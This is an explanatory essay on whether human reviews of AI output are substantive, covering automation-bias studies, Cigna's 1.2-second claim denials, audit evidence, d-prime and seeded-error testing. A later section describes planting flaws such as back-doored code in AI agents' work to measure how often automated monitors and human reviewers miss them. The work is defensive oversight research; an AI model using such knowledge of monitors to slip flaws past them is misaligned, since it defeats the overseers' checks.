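Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each error adequately. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

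If at least 13 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft and at most nine sent that draft unedited, then at least four edited it without correcting the error. An edit history would record those edits, and a clinic might take them as proof that the doctors had checked the message.

The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so it cannot show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A doctor who answered the child's parents from scratch might also have missed the ketoacidosis. Doctors may be warier in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

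### Automation bias

The usual explanation for such results is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed it to how people divide their attention.

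A randomised trial can show whether bad advice itself makes doctors perform worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

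Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors may have been nearer 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

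The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could be help that only one group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that had a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, and incorrect advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

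Doctors do not always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics where some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets. These doctors could question and examine the patient themselves, while someone who reviews a written draft often has only the draft to go on.

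### Rare errors

Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the message study contained no planted error. Biro and colleagues suspect that this made the doctors less vigilant, because people become more complacent as a machine becomes more reliable. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which measures the potential harm in AI medical advice, also warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain.

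A more accurate tool can be safer even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a tool makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 drafts. The reviewer sees errors all the time and catches 80 of them, so 20 reach patients. A better tool makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer has almost stopped expecting any and catches just five, so 15 reach patients. The review now removes five errors instead of 80, and the clinic pays as much for it as before.

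Experiments may understate this effect. The researchers planted errors in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and 50% of one group's diagnostic cases. Few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong so often, and frequent errors give reviewers good reason to stay alert. But these studies did not compare different error rates, so they can't show how much the rarity of errors affects reviewers.

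### Fluent answers and convincing citations

People often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but reviewers can't rely on that sign with a language model, which can write a wrong answer in the same assured prose as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but says the studies it covers did not test this directly.

The evidence about citations is better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions unaided, then showed them the answers of CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers and could change their own answers.

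In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. When physicians thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one citation did, they kept it in 8 of 23 (35%).

These physicians had looked at the cited evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and it led them away from the right answer. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the physicians may already have been less sure of themselves in the 23 cases.

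Explanations from the AI do not reliably prevent its errors from misleading reviewers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Missing source material

Some errors are invisible to anyone who reads only the output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a complete reference, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a reviewer has to search the literature to find out. In early 2026, roughly one biomedical paper in 277 cited a non-existent work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also mentions a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. The 12% growth rate in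 the heat-pump report is the same kind of error.

People also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An employer can therefore weaken a review without changing the reviewer's hours or job title, for example by moving the patient records that the reviewer checks against to a separate program that takes five minutes to open.

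### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose a clinic's AI writes 200 drafts a day, and checking each one properly, including looking at the patient's record, takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but the clinic has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day. She can check 80 drafts properly and leave the other 120 (60%) unread, or she can open all 200 and spend 2.4 minutes on each.

Whether it is better to check 80 drafts properly or skim all 200 depends on how quickly people find errors. Suppose ten of the 200 drafts contain a serious error and a six-minute check finds such an error 80% of the time. If she picks 80 drafts at random, about four will contain an error, and she will find about three of them. To do as well by skimming, she would have to find nearly a third of the ten errors while spending only 2.4 minutes on each draft. If opening the record alone takes three minutes,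 she will find only the errors that are obvious from the draft.

Skimming still looks better in the clinic's records, which show 200 reviews under the second plan. Under the first plan, they show 120 unreviewed messages, which may break a rule or alarm a manager.

Primary-care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That averages 36 seconds per message, much less than 2.4 minutes, although some messages need only a glance.

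Clinics usually adopt AI drafts to save time, so a slow review is unwelcome. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on the first large-scale study of a patient portal with AI drafts, which found that errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing. If checking a draft takes longer than writing the reply, a manager has to shorten the check or give up the time savings.

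*Flow-by-Flow* argues that reviews become nominal when volume exceeds reviewers' capacity persistently, not just for a day. A persistent excess is likely if submitters can add output with little effort while the number of reviewers grows slowly. The software company whose engineers doubled their pull requests was in a similar position.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most extreme reported case of fast review involved a conventional algorithm, not generative AI. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, used an algorithm called PXDX to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. PXDX flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained while working with The Capitol Forum, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022,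 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Many states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them on medical grounds. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said that the doctors using Cigna's PXDX system saw no patient records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they can result in denial of payment but not of care. Two members have since sued, alleging that Cigna failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

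At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 90 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors. He considered the system an efficient way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

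The doctors would also have heard about few of their mistakes. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna denied his $350 claim for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

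### Responsibility without power to refuse

The doctor whose signature was on van Terheyden's denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to Cigna's records. She was the person he could blame by name, though others had designed the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

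A lack of power can also weaken the review itself. A reviewer who is not allowed to delay a release has little reason to look for faults, because finding one would only show that she knew about it. Her employer still has a named reviewer on record. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off on an AI system's work needs the evidence, time and powers to act.

A company can't always avoid liability by blaming the person closest to the error. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this argument. A company that has to compensate a customer can still discipline an employee who approved the message.

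The evidence that reviews become nominal when reviewers lack authority comes from case studies. None of the experiments described here varied the reviewers' authority. Authority alone is also not enough, since most of the doctors in the message study missed the errors even though they could rewrite every word.

### What people added in 106 experiments

If reviewers miss so much, they might add nothing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

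Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | Experiments included | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
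| The better of the two alone | Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two alone | People did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | The AI did better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People added value when they were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

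Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A rule that requires a human to confirm each decision, but sets no standard for that person's competence, could therefore lower accuracy if the person is worse at the task than the software.

However, average accuracy is an incomplete measure of a safety check because it ignores how serious each error is. A doctor who corrects one fatal dose and wrongly changes three harmless sentences has made more drafts worse than better, but her review is still worth having.

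The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants weren't told the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback, and their results were somewhat better. The difference was clearest when the AI explained its advice, where *g* was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

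Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, since no study had varied the feedback itself. But the idea makes sense, because a reviewer who never finds out which approvals were mistakes can't learn when the AI is unreliable. At Cigna, almost nobody appealed.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the failure of reviewers should change the law. He says the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot provide the protection that oversight policies promise against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also argues that by assuming people can, the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm algorithms cause.

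A benefits agency, for example, might not let an unreliable algorithm cut people's payments by itself, but might approve it if a caseworker has to confirm each cut. If she confirms nearly all of them, the claimants are no safer, but the oversight rule makes the flawed system look legitimate because the agency can point to her review. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

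Later research gives some reason to doubt his view of what people can do. The dermatologists in the CORA study did not defer blindly to the AI, and kept their correct answers in about 65% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues think experiments have understated people's abilities because participants could not learn. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work.

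Li and colleagues defend a role for people on other grounds. They accept that validated software can do routine checking, but hold that people must still authorise and revise the goals an AI system serves. This is an argument for human authority over the system as a whole, which is compatible with Green's proposal, but not for asking a caseworker to confirm 200 payment cuts a day.

These replies weaken Green's first point more than his second. If some reviewers do well under good conditions, a law that requires a reviewer but not those conditions still offers false security. And if the research is too artificial to show that oversight fails, it can't show that oversight works either, so his demand for evidence from the agency is still reasonable.

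### Reviews that can work

Competent reviewers are the best-supported remedy. In the CORA study, specialists answered each question alone, then again after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Because they answered first, they had their own view to compare with CORA's. A reviewer who starts by reading the draft has no such view, though the study didn't test whether the order matters.

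AI can also help people check AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a design like the Pakistan trial's. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

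The gain could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, and the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A traffic light could also create its own automation bias. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light will reassure the physician about a wrong answer.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found similar strengths and limits in scientific peer review. When AI reviewers raised points that human reviewers had missed, expert scientists judged 81.8% of those points correct. But AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did, and a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. A journal would therefore gain more by adding one AI reviewer to its human panel than by replacing the panel with three, though nearly one in five of the extra points would be wrong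 and someone would have to spend time identifying them.

Even when AI improves a person's work, it may be unclear whether the person is needed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

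Selective review handles volume by sending people fewer outputs, for example by involving them only in a few important decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested this in AI-assisted social science, where a lead researcher had to approve a study before it could advance. Three experts assessed 280 runs without knowing how the system had produced each result, and the paper concludes that human oversight makes such research reliable. It counts a refusal to publish a flawed study as a success. This is fair for a safety check, but a researcher who rejected every study would also score perfectly on this measure, so the share of sound studies that are approved matters too.

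The other method is to choose which outputs people see. If the clinic could pick 80 drafts that contained eight of the ten errors, its reviewer would find about six of them in the same eight hours, twice as many as with a random choice. But *Flow-by-Flow* points out that if an AI judges which drafts are risky, its own mistakes affect the choice, and if people judge, they use up the time that the selection was meant to save. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, tested a procedure that used a model's scores to decide which documents should go to a person. The test covered one task and one model, and did not check whether the reviewers would have found the errors. No one had validated the scores as a measure of the model's confidence in its answers.

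The clinic could avoid part of this problem with fixed rules that need no judgement about a draft's quality, such as sending the doctor every message that concerns a child, names a drug, or mentions chest pain or a swollen leg. Such rules would probably have flagged three of the four errors in the message study. The outdated vaccination advice would have gone out unread unless the clinic had thought to include vaccines in the rules.

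## How to test whether a review was substantive

Auditors have long had to judge whether a review in a company's files happened as described. They separate what a company says it does from what its procedures make possible, and both of these from what it can prove. An article on the legal news site Mondaq applies the distinction to policies that promise "human review" of AI output. For the heat-pump report, it would work like this:

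- The control is *stated* if the consultancy's policy requires a consultant to review every AI-written report before a client receives it.
- The control is *built into the work* if the software can't send a report until she approves it, and if she has the sources, a free afternoon and permission to delay delivery.
- The control is *shown to operate* if the firm has evidence that she used the time and the sources, and that her reviews stop faulty reports.

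The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American auditing firms, warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a control is effective, although companies often offer one as proof that the control operates. An auditor should look at the steps the reviewer took, the information she used, and her competence and authority. If a manager signs a monthly comparison of budgeted and actual spending, the auditor would ask which differences she investigated and what she concluded.

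Auditors themselves often skip this work. *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012), from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, lists insufficient testing of such management reviews among the failures its inspectors found. The PCAOB addressed the subject again in an alert to auditors the next year.

COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control, advises companies in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) to treat AI outputs as "assertions requiring evidence rather than facts". In one of its examples, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the matches after seeing only the AI's output is relying on the AI. If she redoes the matching for all or some of the entries, she has evidence of her own, but her signature doesn't show whether she did this.

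### What the evidence can show

A firm can collect at least eight kinds of evidence about a review:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether a thorough check was possible | The file may have been open over lunch |
| Material opened | Whether the reviewer had the sources in front of her | She may have opened a source without comparing it with the text |
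| Edits | That she read the passages she changed | Changes of style can leave every error in place, and a sound output needs no edits |
| Rejection rate | That she sometimes says no | She may reject the wrong outputs |
| Written reasons | What she considered | She can copy them from an earlier review or have an AI write them |
| Blind second review | Whether someone who hasn't seen her verdict agrees with it | Both reviewers may miss the same error |
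| Seeded errors | What share of known errors she catches | Known errors may be easier to find than real ones |
| Errors found after release | Some of what the review missed | Nobody may ever notice the others |

The time spent on a review can rule out a substantive check more reliably than it can confirm one. A consultant who approved eleven ten-page reports in an hour spent less than six minutes on each, which is too little time to check the figures. If she had spent three hours on one report, she would have had time to check it properly, but she might have spent those hours polishing the prose.

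A record of the sources she opened is more informative, because the review requires comparing figures with their sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much such look-ups matter by having an AI model review short financial briefs, some containing one wrong figure. The model could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught about a third of the errors with one look-up and all of them with nine. The result doesn't carry over directly to human reviewers, who may look at the right line and still miss the discrepancy.

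A reviewer's written reasons are useful when someone else can check them. "Figures verified" could go on any report, but "Page six gives growth as 12%, but the source gives 1.2%" shows what the reviewer compared. A colleague can confirm it in a minute.

Chan and colleagues propose a log that records what kind of human review each output had, how much AI helped with the review, and whether people found each defect during review, before production or afterwards. The log can't show what share of all errors the reviewers caught, because it leaves out errors nobody has found. If reviewers find 40 errors and customers report another ten, the reviewers caught 80% of the known errors, but only 40% of the total if 50 more remain undiscovered.

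### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

Firms can count rejections easily, and a reviewer who never rejects anything looks suspicious. But suppose 2% of a firm's outputs are faulty. Reviewer A catches 80% of the faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. Reviewer B doesn't read anything and rejects 3.56% of outputs at random. For every 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
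|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected, of 200 | 160 | about 7 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 9,800 | 196 | about 349 |
| All outputs rejected | 356 | 356 |
| All outputs approved | 9,644 | 9,644 |
| Faulty outputs among those approved | 40 (0.41%) | about 193 (2%) |

Reviewers A and B both approve 96.44% of outputs, so a manager who looks only at approvals can't tell them apart. But A has removed most of the faults, while the outputs B approves are as likely to be faulty as unreviewed ones.

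Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Someone who approves everything is right about 98% of outputs, because 98% are sound. A is right about only 97.64%, because she makes 236 mistakes, missing 40 faults and needlessly rejecting 196 sound outputs. A firm that rewarded accuracy alone would prefer the person who approves everything.

A blind second review can also be falsely reassuring, because two reviewers who reject at random will still agree on most outputs. Two reviewers like B, who reject this way, would agree on 93.1% of outputs, compared with 95.5% for two like A, assuming that they make their mistakes independently. The difference is much clearer if the firm looks only at rejections. When one reviewer like A rejects an output, the other also rejects it 37% of the time, compared with less than 4% for two reviewers like B.

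Independent judgments can improve decisions as well as test them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time. The gain shrinks if all three tend to miss the same errors, which could easily happen if a false figure looks plausible.

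Seeded errors distinguish A from B most directly. If the firm places 50 known errors among the real outputs, A should catch about 40 and B about two.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

Catching seeded errors isn't enough, because a reviewer could catch all 50 by rejecting everything. The firm also needs to know how she treats sound outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise, combines the two. The *hit rate* (H) is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of sound outputs that she rejects. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

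d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% is at 0, 80% is at 0.84 and 2% is at −2.05. Reviewer A's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. Reviewer B rejects 3.56% of faulty outputs and the same share of sound ones, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0.

Suppose every output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another, centred higher, for faulty ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the index d′ as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The reviewer's *criterion*, which is separate from d′, is how much suspicion she needs before she rejects an output.

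Reviewer A could therefore change her results without becoming better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones. If she became stricter and rejected 10% of sound outputs, she would catch about 95% of the faulty ones with the same d′ of 2.9. A clinic checking drug doses might want this, though a newspaper that has to publish 200 short articles a day might not.

The formula assumes that the two curves have the same width. Gan and Gan (2026), who propose measuring reviewers this way in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a different index if test results show that the widths differ.

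### How many seeds are enough

A small test can expose B, but it can't measure A precisely. If A catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate is 67% to 89%. If she catches eight of ten, the interval is 49% to 94%. If a manager ranked reviewers on ten seeded errors each, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

The estimate of d′ also depends on the sound outputs in the test, which firms may be tempted to leave out. By the standard approximation that Gan and Gan use, a test with 50 seeded errors and 50 sound outputs would give A's d′ a standard error of about 0.46, so her true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.8. Adding 150 seeded errors would reduce the standard error only to 0.42, while adding 150 sound outputs would reduce it to 0.29.

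Sound outputs help more because A rarely rejects them. She would reject one of 50 on average, so one more or fewer would greatly change her estimated false-alarm rate. If she rejected none, the formula would give an infinite d′, so researchers apply a small correction. Someone also has to verify that the outputs labelled sound are sound, or the firm might count a correct rejection as a false alarm.

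### Weapons that aren't there

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' real bags, a technique called threat image projection. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows her whether it was projected. In Britain, threat image projection is a regulated part of cabin-baggage screening, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that the company has supported it for over 20 years.

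*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screening machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many threats a screener must see before her score reliably measures her performance, and whether the score predicts how well she finds real weapons.

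To measure reliability, the study split each screener's results in two and compared the halves. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences between them, and the rest is chance. About 100 projected threats per screener were enough to reach 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but testing experts recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 threats in half a year.

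To answer the second question, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore distinguished better screeners from worse ones, but they overstated how often screeners found real items, since hit rates were higher for projected threats.

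Clinical laboratories in the United States face a similar test. They must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

### Testing the people who oversee AI

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see whether automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI notice them. In a November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, throughout their agents' work and report the share that both the monitors and the reviewers miss.

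The combined miss rate would need to be split between the monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose the monitors pass 60 of 100 planted flaws to the reviewers, who catch 48 of them. The combined miss rate is 52%, but the reviewers caught 80% of the flaws they saw. Of the 52 missed flaws, 40 never reached the reviewers, so fixing the monitors would help much more than hiring better reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest giving managers deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how often the managers override them. This would test whether managers have the authority to intervene as well as whether they are paying attention. For the same reason, a test of the heat-pump reports should record whether the report was stopped. If the consultant notices the planted error but her manager sends the report anyway, she was competent to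 find the error but didn't have the authority to stop the report.

The result of the test also depends on what reviewers are told. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing judgments about AI output. The tester first works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces exactly one error. Reviewers then see the material under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one explicitly asking for an audit. If the consultant finds the 12% figure only when told to look for errors, she is competent but probably doesn't check as carefully in her daily work.

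Gan and Gan add a test that compares reviewers' performance with and without automated help. In one of their simulated examples, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors with an automated checker and 50% without it, at the same false-alarm rate of 5%. Their d′ falls from 2.99 to 1.65. A firm that tested them only with the checker running would overestimate how many errors they would catch if it failed. An observational study of colonoscopies that Gan and Gan describe provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The decline may reflect lost skill, different patients or less effort.

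Other researchers have used signal detection to study how advice and explanations affect reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people using two different AI tools can be equally accurate but require different amounts of evidence before deciding. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference. The paper also reports that when tools help people examine hypotheses, people require about as much evidence as they would without AI.

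The clearest demonstration so far uses AI models as reviewers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2026, not the public services study with the same main title) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the accompanying explanation said the recommendation had been checked. The models caught over 99% of the errors whatever the explanation, so counting only caught errors would have made them look almost perfect. But as the explanations became more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

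### Seeds that are too easy, and measures that become targets

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A firm that planted only wrong numbers would not discover this kind of weakness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

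Reviewers can also learn to recognise the seeds. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the projected threats to be unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images, which came from two sets of about 1,000 each. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Airports can replace the images that screeners find most often. A consultancy would similarly have to stop multiplying growth rates by ten once its staff expected that error.

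Reviewers stay more alert when errors are frequent, which is one reason airports add fake threats to X-ray images of bags. A one-week audit with many seeded errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers do in the other 51 weeks. Seeding errors permanently at a low rate avoids this problem, but Buser and colleagues mention another. Screeners who only ever see fake threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat.

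Any of the measures in the table can become a target. Reviewers judged by time can leave files open, and those judged by edits can make trivial changes. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If a firm did this with hit rates alone, its reviewers could score well by rejecting anything doubtful, leaving other people to deal with the false alarms. Including sound outputs in the score makes this harder, but reviewers would still have a reason to warn each other about the seeds.

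Staff may reasonably object to being watched, since recording time spent and material opened means logging what each reviewer does on her computer all day. Seeded errors require less surveillance because the employer only needs her decisions on the test items, although she may feel that her employer is trying to trick her. It is fairer to tell reviewers that seeds exist without saying where, as airports do when they test baggage screeners. A firm can also pool the results to check whether its review process works. Ten reviewers with ten seeds each give a useful estimate for the team, but not for any one reviewer.

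How long seeding takes depends on how quickly people work. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to check about 3,450 outputs to encounter 100 seeds. Someone who checks 80 patient messages a day would take 43 working days. A consultant who reviews two long reports a day would take almost seven years. For slow work, a firm can use seeds to test a team or a procedure, but has to judge individuals in other ways, such as by having an expert redo a sample of their reviews.

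Every seeded error must also be removed if the reviewer approves it. The projected image of a gun disappears when the screener moves on, but a false drug dose in a message could reach the patient. The software therefore has to hold back test messages whatever the reviewer decides, without letting her see that it does.

### The price of telling the truth

Seeded errors can show whether a reviewer catches mistakes, but not who wrote the output. Determining that still depends largely on what people declare, and those who honestly declare AI use can lose others' trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss of trust was smaller among participants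 who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose it, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an author by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. If she cares only about trust, she does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Since text detectors are unreliable, the chance will often be far lower.

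A study cited in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found that people consider employees who get help from AI less competent and less motivated than those who get help from a person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites findings that disclosing AI help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose it.

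It is harder to establish how many people hide their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and other students'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for others at almost 90%, as Imas explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. The researchers suspect students are ashamed to admit using it. But as KQED points out, the students may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI, so the 30-point gap isn't a measure of lying.

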